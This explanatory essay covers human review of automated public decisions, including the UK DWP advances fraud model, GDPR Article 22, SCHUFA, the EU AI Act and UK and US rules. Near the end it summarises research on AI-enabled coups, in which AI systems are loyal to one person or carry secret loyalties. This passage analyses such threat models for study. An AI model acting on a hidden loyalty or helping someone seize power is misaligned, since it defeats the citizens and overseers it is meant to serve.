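# Human Review in AI-Assisted Public Administration: Costs, Legitimacy and Evidence

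## What human review in automated government is

Human review in automated government means that a person checks a computer system's output before or after a public authority acts on it. The system can be anything from a set of fixed rules to a current AI model. If it makes, recommends or prepares an official decision, such as whether to pay a benefit, it is an *automated decision system*. Governments now use AI widely, though not always for decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 36 of its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) and found that 35 used AI in at least one area of government.

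*Deliberate friction* is a step that a government keeps on purpose, although it takes staff and time, so that people can examine, delay or refuse a decision. Officials and scholars disagree about whether these steps still control outcomes, what they cost, and whether they give citizens better reason to accept a decision.

### One request for an advance

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low pay or out of work. New claimants wait for their first payment, and those who cannot manage until then may ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. Since 2021 it has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests.

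*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP transparency record of December 2025, describes how DWP screens requests for advances for fraud. The model was trained on the outcomes of earlier requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. A DWP employee reviews the available information on high-risk requests and approves or declines them. Requests that no fraud control flags are approved automatically. DWP's assurance that there is "always a human intervention and decision" therefore covers requests that the model flags, not those approved automatically.

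DWP tells the employee neither the risk rating nor that a model made the referral, and it mixes requests from a random control group into the same stream. The stated aim is to guard against human bias. Other agencies show staff the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they attended to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in between, and were unlikely to change a decision to fit the score.

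There are five points at which people can affect what happens to a request for an advance, and the employee who reads the request acts at only one of them.

DWP chose the model long before the claimant applied. It had previously required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It replaced that check with the model and other data-driven controls, arguing that demanding evidence from everyone would be inefficient and burden honest claimants. Adopting the model therefore also affected which claimants would meet an official at all.

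The model produces only a probability, as the barristers' magazine *Counsel* explains, so someone also has to set the threshold above which staff review a claimant. A lower threshold catches more fraud but makes more honest people wait while staff check them. Weighing those delays against the money saved is a policy decision, even when the agency receives the threshold as a technical setting. DWP's public record does not include the threshold.

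The third opportunity is the review. When the model flags a request and the employee then approves it, the median delay is one day longer than for automatic approvals.

After a refusal the claimant can appeal in the ordinary way, or simply ask again. DWP has no separate appeal process for requests that the model picked out. It would be hard to use one, since an employee who does not know that a model made the referral cannot tell the claimant about it. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argues that people need to know when an automated tool has played a part in a decision about them if they are to exercise their rights. Trendall (2026) reports her view in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

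Finally, someone decides whether the programme continues. DWP did so in July 2025 in its *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025). The assessment found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials refused the two groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates. Some age groups were also flagged more often, even though their flags were less likely to be correct. DWP judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running and promised to retrain it. No reviewer could have found these patterns by reading requests one at a time, because they appear only in a year's data.

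### Four kinds of friction

Most people think of friction as case review, but governments can also use other kinds. The right-hand column below applies each kind to the advances programme. The first entry comes from DWP's practice, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Kind | What happens | Meant to prevent | For advances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case review | A person checks a single output, before or after it takes effect | Error | An employee examines a flagged request |
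| Deliberation by a group | Several people discuss a matter and decide it together, often at regular meetings | Bias | A panel goes through a sample of refusals every month |
| Rotation | The agency replaces or reassigns reviewers, at set intervals or at random | Capture | A new team takes over the fairness assessment every two years |
| Ratification | A rule, plan or batch of decisions lapses, or never takes effect, without a formal human vote or signature | Unapproved policy | The model stops unless a committee votes each year to renew it |

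The reasoning differs from row to row. A reviewer looks for mistakes in one file, such as an identity document that the software misread or an innocent change of address that looks like fraud. A group guards against the bias of any one reviewer, on the assumption that its members are not all biased in the same direction. Rotation guards against capture, which develops more slowly. A reviewer who works for years beside the same managers or the same supplier may come to share their interest in a good result, and rotation ends the relationship before that happens. Ratification concerns authority. An official can correctly apply a threshold in every case even if nobody with a mandate ever agreed to it, and case review will not reveal this.

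All four put the burden on government. Fees, long forms and compulsory appointments also slow things down, but they put the burden on the citizen. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies this second kind of friction as a defence against surges of AI-written claims and complaints. It finds that measures such as fees are the fastest to deploy but often make access to services less equal. Government can also replace one kind of friction with the other. When DWP gave up universal appointments, it removed friction for most claimants and gave its own staff a smaller number of requests to examine.

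### When nothing looks like a decision

Case review requires an individual case, which much government software does not produce. This software sorts files into queues, allocates staff or money, or passes tasks between agencies, work that can be called *automated government coordination*. Its outputs are places in a line, which people seldom think of as decisions about anyone.

Brazil's Alice system, for example, continuously scans public procurement for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023, according to the OECD, it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits involving contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Alice strongly influences which contracts auditors examine, although it does not decide whether a contract is improper. An auditor who reviews every contract on the resulting list still does not see the ones the software left out.

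Routing is also easy to leave out of the public account. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The government's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Read strictly, that is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to an employee for a payment decision and not to investigators. But the reply covers only direct referrals. The following month IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims its staff should review. DWP again said that staff would make all the decisions.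 The model would still determine who has to go through a review, which is the only part of the process that claimants with correct payments would experience.

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes newer systems in which several coordinated AI agents break down a task and pursue it over long periods with little supervision, while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. The World Economic Forum (2026) points out that such systems follow workflows that cut across ministries and agencies, such as eligibility assessment or permit issuance. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency already has guidance for systems that plan tasks, coordinate work and trigger actions on their own, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. A government that wants a person in such a process has to specify where.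 The person might approve the goal, inspect each hand-off between agencies, or sign the letter at the end, but someone who only signs the letter may know very little about how it was produced.

### Helping to decide, and correcting afterwards

Writers define "human oversight" differently. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses the term only for human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it much more broadly, as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. In their view, people oversee a system by monitoring it and intervening when needed, and this oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

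Johann Laux, an Oxford researcher and one of Gaube's co-authors, has proposed classifying overseers by their "counterfactual influence", meaning whether they could have changed the original decision. *First-degree* overseers have this influence because they help to make the decision, as the DWP employee does with a flagged request. *Second-degree* overseers, such as appeal bodies and auditors, can only correct a decision after it has been made.

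A tribunal can be a second-degree overseer even if it has far more power than the employee whose refusal it reverses, because the degree of oversight does not depend on rank. The claimant notices the timing. An advance covers the weeks before the first regular payment, so an appeal that succeeds after those weeks comes too late to serve that purpose.

It is less clear whether the people who build a system count as overseers. Whoever sets the threshold has counterfactual influence over every request without seeing any of them. Laux would decide case by case whether developers should have an overseer's duties.

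Second-degree oversight can also cover a whole programme. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the advances model. Its summary, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), records an onsite visit, discussions of classified data, and an assurance that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This assurance is consistent with DWP's own finding that the model flags non-UK nationals more often, because features that appear unrelated to nationality can still be more common among foreign claimants. But the public cannot check the reasoning because the evidence is secret.

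Gaube and colleagues divide overseers into three layers. Real-time overseers stop or change single outputs, systemic overseers monitor results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. *System-level oversight* is a broader term for control over whether and how an agency uses a system at all, through justification, testing, audit and public approval. It is still patchy among the 36 countries in the OECD survey, of which 14 require a risk assessment before an AI system goes into use, 12 have internal review committees, and 11 carry out audits afterwards.

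### Overrides and what they can tell

An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the machine's output. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. A *false override* replaces a correct output with a wrong one, so a reviewer can make a system worse as well as better. Besides overriding an output, a reviewer can halt the process, pass the case to someone senior, or ask for the model to be retrained.

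In the advances programme, an employee overrides the model by approving a request it flagged. Trendall reports that DWP told Parliament its staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. In those cases, staff agreed with the model. Calculating an override rate also requires the number of flagged requests that staff approved, and DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, saying that publication could help fraudsters.

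The rate at which reviewers change the machine's decisions would be hard to interpret even if it were published. A low rate could mean that the machine decides well or that reviewers barely check its work. Review is a *rubber stamp* when it approves almost everything without any examination that could have led to a refusal.

DWP's staff review a random control group of requests as well as those the model flags. An employee who refused everything, or refused at random, would turn down both groups at the same rate. DWP reports that the model is about three times more effective at finding fraud risk than the random sample, judged by the staff's decisions, so the staff must be responding to something in the files. This doesn't show that their decisions are right, because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever an employee goes on to refuse the payment. If officials have long been too suspicious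 of some type of claimant, a model that learns from past outcomes can pick up that suspicion and flag such people, and each new refusal then counts as a correct flag. False overrides are also hidden, because when an employee wrongly approves a fraudulent request that the model flagged, DWP counts the flag as the model's mistake. Finding either kind of error requires establishing the truth of a case without relying on the reviewer's verdict.

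### Three positions

Green summarises two reasons some people want to keep humans in the process: officials with discretion can respond to individual circumstances, and automated decisions can leave the people affected without a real chance to inspect and challenge them. Others would remove routine human review. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" because of a lack of resources. Rojas would instead let AI agents work with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring. Green takes a third position, that agencies should control the system as a whole rather than rely on people to review individual cases. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human review it proposes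 works, and win public approval.

They disagree about whether reviewers catch more errors than they introduce, and how much staff time and delay any improvement is worth. They also disagree about whether people have more reason to accept a decision that an official has reviewed but not changed, and whether controls on a whole system can protect a person whose case it gets wrong.

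## What laws require of the human reviewer

Many laws require a person in an automated process, but they differ in what that person has to do. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them into three groups by their main requirement. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores. Several of the rules have changed since the survey appeared in 2022, but its groups are still a good way to sort them.

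Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU, Argentina and Kenya prohibit such decisions by default. Brazil allows them but gives the people affected certain protections. Twelve of the laws include a right to have a person review the decision afterwards.

Fourteen documents stress that officials must keep their discretion. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended its tool for scoring reports of child neglect by saying that supervisors had "full discretion over call screening decisions". The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin reasoned similarly when they allowed judges to consult risk scores in sentencing, since judges remained free to give the scores little weight. The requirement is only that officials have this power, so an agency can meet it without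 showing that anyone uses it.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters recognised that a person can be present and contribute nothing. Only two of the seven were laws or bills, and none defined the word precisely. Green identified three components that run through them:

- Reviewers need the competence and authority to disagree with the machine.
- They need to understand how it works and reaches its output.
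- They need to consider all the information relevant to the case, without depending on the machine's recommendation.

It can be hard to meet the last two together. DWP hides the model's role from its employees, which makes them more likely to judge each file on its contents, but they cannot understand the limits of a model they do not know about. If an agency shows its staff the score and trains them to interpret it, they may rely on the score rather than the file's contents.

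### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public authorities.

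In 2018 guidance that Green quotes, European data protection authorities required oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an agency avoid the restriction by having someone press a button.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on another way of avoiding the limits on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one for a decision it had not made, and the bank could not have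 explained a score it had not calculated.

The ruling concerned private credit, but public authorities also buy scores and pass them between departments. If officials almost always follow such a score, having an official sign the final decision may not take the process outside Article 22. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), reports that several national governments also wanted to keep that structure. The May compromise text restored the "right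 not to be subject" wording. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reads this as preserving the prohibition in principle that the Court had endorsed in SCHUFA.

The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions adopt an amendment.

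### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a matter of product safety. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in public benefits, asylum, education and policing, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems. The provider, which develops the system, must design it for oversight, and the deployer, here the public authority, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. For some biometric systems, two people must confirm a match.

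Article 14 also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that the Act names no other.

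Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's duty about automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on the supplier alone. A system's design can encourage people to over-rely on it, but so can their motivation and the way their organisation runs. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many files an agency gives each official in a day. The agency must choose competent overseers, but the duty about automation bias does not extend to it. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether awareness of the bias is enough, and whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

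One of their suggestions is that the Act's harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers that follow these technical specifications get a legal presumption of compliance, but most of the standards do not exist yet. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

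The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were missing. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Rules for the listed uses, such as benefits and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027, so in late 2026 Article 14 does not yet bind a welfare agency. Rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

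### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since changed its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, allows public bodies and companies to make most significant decisions by machine alone. They must tell the people affected about the decision and let them make representations, contest it, and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

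The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. This shifts more of the work to claimants. Green had already objected that a right to intervention after the fact helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and that the harm may come before the remedy.

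The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful.

The same Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore doesn't count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but didn't take it.

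### Rules in North America

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal agencies, requires more human involvement when a decision's likely impact is greater. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact required specific points where a person could intervene, and a person had to make the final decision. At the lower impact levels, the system could decide alone.

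New York State's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), signed in December 2024, originally defined meaningful review in unusual detail. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. Agencies could not use automated systems to deliver public assistance without such review. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the emphasis to disclosing employment tools and keeping an inventory of the state's AI, so the 2024 text is more useful for understanding what its drafters meant by meaningful review than for determining what agencies must do now.

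The main federal rule is an executive policy, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must assess each system's impact, train the staff who use it, and give people a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

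### What adding a person changes

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a London public-sector guide from LOTI and Shoosmiths, explains that human review can have two legal functions. The law may require an agency to carry out the review. Review also helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and therefore which rules the agency has to follow.

| Rule | Legal effect of adding a human reviewer |
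| --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | Meaningful review takes the decision outside the restriction, unless the score was in effect the decision |
| UK Act, general rules | Meaningful involvement removes the limits and safeguards specific to automated decisions |
| UK Act, intelligence services | An opportunity to intervene is enough to take the decision outside the category |
| US M-25-21 | The agency can argue that the output was not a principal basis, so the safeguards do not apply |
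| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and does not remove the high-risk label |
| Canada's directive (2021 text) | A human final decision is a condition of using the system where the impact is high |
| LOADinG Act (2024 text) | Meaningful review is a condition of using the system for public assistance |

The first four rules give agencies a reason to add a person even if that person contributes little. An agency that adds a reviewer may be able to skip the notices and the procedure for contesting automated decisions, and it reduces its exposure to penalties. These penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. The salary of someone who approves files is small by comparison. Green warned that Article 22 could encourage rubber-stamping for this reason. The requirement that involvement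 be meaningful is supposed to remove the incentive, but it can do so only if somebody checks that agencies meet it.

Under the AI Act, a system for one of the listed uses can also be exempt from the high-risk class if it does not materially influence the outcome, for instance because it only prepares a file for a person to assess. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exemption, and they include much of the software that scores claimants.

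In the United States, the argument is about border enforcement. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using human review to avoid the high-impact label. The piece is an opinion article, and Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, but it draws on the department's inventory of AI uses. In that inventory, DHS classed several tools that are presumed high-impact under the memorandum as not high-impact, saying it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions or taking action.

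One of these tools is Anduril's Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which scans the landscape, judges whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS reasons that the system "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise comes into view. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. On this view, the tower's output is a principal basis for sending officers, and an encounter with those officers can seriously affect a migrant's rights and safety.

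Both sides have a case, because they are talking about different decisions. The alert may be most of the information agents have when they decide where to go, but it may matter little once they arrive, see who is there and decide whether to make an arrest. Still, the department's reason, as Froude reports it, that officials did not rely fully on the output, is weak under the memorandum's wording, because an output can be *a* principal basis for a decision alongside others.

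SCHUFA similarly involved a machine that produced a signal and people who acted on it. The Court of Justice asked how heavily those people relied on the signal. If American agencies had to answer that question, the presence of a border agent would not settle the classification, and DHS would need evidence of what agents do after an alert. The classification matters because a tool without the label needs no impact assessment under the memorandum and no route of appeal.

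### What a court or regulator can check

A regulator has to look at the conditions in which a reviewer worked, because nobody can inspect the reviewer's thoughts. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists the conditions that the British regulator considers relevant. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

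Timing is the easiest criterion to check. The review has to take place in every case, before the agency applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Checking a sample doesn't count as meaningful involvement in the files outside it. The work of the system's designers doesn't count either, because they finished it before any of the cases arose. The ICO's criteria set no minimum time per file, but an inspector can work out the average. An official who clears 400 files in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each.

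An inspector can check reviewers' authority by reading their instructions and asking what happens when they disagree with the system. If reviewers need a manager's permission to depart from its output but can accept it with one click, they have less discretion than their job description suggests.

Training also leaves records, but the ICO's criterion is demanding, since reviewers should be able to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The DWP employee who does not know that a model flagged a request could hardly meet it. DWP might answer that someone who never sees the model's output isn't relying on it, so the decision to refuse is human from the start, but that would not cover the requests that DWP approves automatically. The ICO counts approval of a benefit as a decision with legal effect, so these approvals may be solely automated decisions even though they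 favour the claimant.

The ICO also expects organisations to record how the human took part. A good log could include which documents the reviewer opened, for how long, and what changed as a result. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and many logs may therefore contain little evidence of it.

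A complete log can prove that a reviewer never opened the file, but it cannot show whether a reviewer who read everything and agreed with the machine did so from judgment or from habit. To prove automation bias, a claimant would have to show that the reviewer followed the machine when the evidence pointed elsewhere. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions it will be difficult, or even impossible, to identify the correct outcome and so establish that the reviewer made a mistake.

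## The case for keeping people in the process

A reviewer's habit of agreeing with the machine may or may not matter, depending on what the reviewer is there to do. One purpose is to *correct* decisions by finding and fixing errors in individual cases, which takes time with the file and knowledge of the rules. Another is to *refuse* to take part in an action, even if the paperwork is in order. Refusing does not require a close reading of each file, but the official has to understand what the order is for, and the refusal has to stop the work, slow it down or make it public.

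People who want to keep humans in automated government have four separate arguments, and not all of them need reviewers who correct.

### A hearing before someone who can change the result

A government that takes away a person's income or medical cover owes that person its reasons and a chance to respond at a hearing. American law calls this procedural due process, and the Supreme Court requires the hearing to come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". Responding is useless if whoever hears the objection cannot understand it or has no power to act on it. So even if software makes the decision, the state has to provide a person who can understand the objection and change the result.

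Danielle Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process* explains how software can make an appeal hearing ineffective. Colorado's benefits system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, although the law allowed no such limits for them. Because the system kept no record of the rules behind each decision, a patient who appealed could not find out which rule had ended her coverage, and the hearing officer had nothing to check the system's decision against.

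Citron wants automated systems to keep an audit trail of every fact and rule that goes into a decision. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias and have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding. Agencies would run test cases, written by independent policy experts, before launching a system and whenever policy changed.

She would also change how courts work out how much procedure a person is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the person's interest, and the errors that an extra safeguard would prevent, against the safeguard's cost. In simplified form, the safeguard is due if

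*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that it prevents a wrong decision, *L* is what that decision would cost the person, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find the coding error behind a $4,000 loss. Even if the expert is certain to find it, the claimant fails the test. But fixing the code also fixes every later case that the error would have affected, at almost no extra cost. If there are 500 such cases, the court should compare $40,000 with about $2 million. Hearings for suspended school pupils are different, because the school has to pay for a new one at every suspension. Citron therefore argues that courts should count all the cases that the software will go on to decide.

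As she acknowledges, the best objection to her argument is that hearing officers tend to trust computers. Courts disqualify an officer who has a personal stake in a case, but not one who believes the machine, so the promise of an impartial reviewer "may be illusory". *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes Nevada's plan to use a tool at the hearing stage itself in unemployment appeals. The tool uses the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend a ruling to a human referee, with the aim of cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees signs the document, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Referees can change the result, but they have little time to find a reason to do so, and disagreeing makes more work.

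Hearings also help only the people who ask for them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw urged agencies to adopt a "quality assurance system" because fair hearings alone would not make decisions accurate. That is a good reason to add quality control, but not to drop hearings. An agency that samples its decisions and finds 2% of them wrong has not yet corrected the errors for the people affected.

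Due process requires a reviewer who examines the case, because a hearing officer who signs every decision without examining it gives the claimant no hearing. This requirement applies only where somebody stands to lose from the decision. For Universal Credit advances, refusals therefore need this review, but automatic approvals do not.

### Facts that no rule anticipated

In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and used an algorithm instead. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the system reduced an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". The entry was true in a sense, and the software followed its rules. A visiting nurse would have seen at once that the rule made no sense for this patient.

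The general argument for keeping people in the process concerns individual justice, which *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Software has to generalise, because its designers choose the relevant facts in advance or a model learns them from past cases, and some claimants will have a relevant fact that nobody foresaw. Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

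However, much of the law deliberately excludes unforeseen facts. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that an instruction to "drive reasonably" leaves room for discussion, whereas a speed limit of 50 miles per hour does not. Similarly, if a benefit has a fixed savings limit, an official cannot act on a claimant's good reason for exceeding it. Binns's argument is therefore strongest where the law uses open terms such as "hardship" or "need". Language models have also weakened one of its premises, since they can read a claimant's letter and respond to a fact that no programmer listed. They do this by generalising from the text they were trained on, but experienced officials also judge new cases partly by comparing them with old ones.

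A more serious problem is that officials who are free to respond to unusual facts can also respond to irrelevant ones. Huq's example is the American federal courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that an automated state would have less empathy, but warns against overstating how much existing bureaucracies have.

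Calo and Citron connect human judgment to the reason agencies exist. American legislatures give agencies power because officials have expertise and can adapt when conditions change. When disabled residents sued Arkansas, officials admitted that they did not know how their system worked. They could not explain its results, correct it or adjust it, so the usual reasons for giving them power no longer applied. Calo and Citron suggest that if an agency only runs software it has bought, Congress could buy the software itself. They don't make the same complaint about private contractors, who can still have expertise, use discretion and give reasons.

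Their evidence comes mostly from lawsuits, which they acknowledge could be the worst cases or only the visible ones. They also accept that officials could in theory learn how their systems work and keep them adjustable, although two decades of experience make them sceptical. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, raise a deeper objection to this kind of argument. They say that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with other good qualities, such as expertise or accuracy, or with public acceptance, which surveys can measure. They judge legitimacy instead by consent, public reason and democratic authorisation, so an expert agency may lack a mandate for what it does even if an elected government has one to run a crude system.

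Individual justice requires a reviewer who looks beyond the fields on the screen and has the discretion to act on what they find. Merely refusing to process the amputee's file would not have restored the care. Calo and Citron's argument instead requires officials who understand the system, and those officials could do much of their work before any case arises. Calo and Citron recommend that agencies adopt technology only where it strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify the agencies' power.

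### Orders that need many hands

In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. They could refuse without examining anyone's tax return because they recognised what the list was for.

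A leader who wants to misuse the state usually needs many people to carry out the plan. Any of them may refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. If software does their work, the leader needs only the people who control the software. On this argument, a state should keep people at the steps where it uses force or takes away something essential, even if machines would do the work better.

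*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a theory of why institutions serve people at all. States have had to consider their citizens' interests to some extent because they depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over that work, the dependence weakens, and this can happen without anyone planning it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines deliberate seizures of power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. One of the proposed remedies is to make AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. That would restore some of the check on people seeking power, provided they cannot retrain or replace the systems.

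The inefficiency of using people is part of the protection. *Desirable Inefficiency*, by Ohm and Frankle, describes how engineers sometimes make computer systems less efficient for similar reasons. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable, adding a 350-microsecond delay to take away the advantage of the fastest traders. An iPhone imposes increasingly long waits after repeated wrong passcodes, which barely affects an owner who mistypes once but greatly slows a thief who has to try thousands of codes. Both delays make sense because the designers wanted fairness or security, not only a way to trade shares or unlock a phone.

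Involving human officials makes government action more expensive. Huq observes that relying only on machines lowers the cost of each further use of a state power. When every arrest or benefit cut takes an hour of somebody's time, ten thousand of them take ten thousand hours. A compulsory waiting period can also slow the state down and costs less than a salaried official, so delay alone doesn't justify keeping people in the process. The stronger reason to keep them is that they can refuse to approve an action.

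Officials often carry out unjust orders rather than refuse them. In July 1942, French police arrested almost 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for the German occupiers. The operation needed thousands of officers, and most of them obeyed. Anyone who defends human review by appealing to officials' consciences has to explain why officials would be more likely to refuse in future.

The argument doesn't require most officials to be brave, though. The police in Paris had lists of more than 27,000 people, and many escaped because someone, in some cases a police officer, warned them. Suppose each official has a 1% chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others. If an order needs 500 officials, the chance that at least one refuses or leaks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, compared with about 5% if it needs five. The chances are not really independent, because people who see their colleagues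 obey are more likely to obey. A leak can also expose an order without stopping it. Keeping people involved therefore makes abuse harder to carry out and to hide, but cannot be relied on to prevent it.

Officials can also obstruct lawful policy. Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences in 2015 after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A judge jailed Davis for contempt, and her deputies issued the licences. Constitutions that divide power already guard against abuse by leaders. Officials' power to refuse needs limits too, such as a duty to give reasons and a court that can quickly decide who is right.

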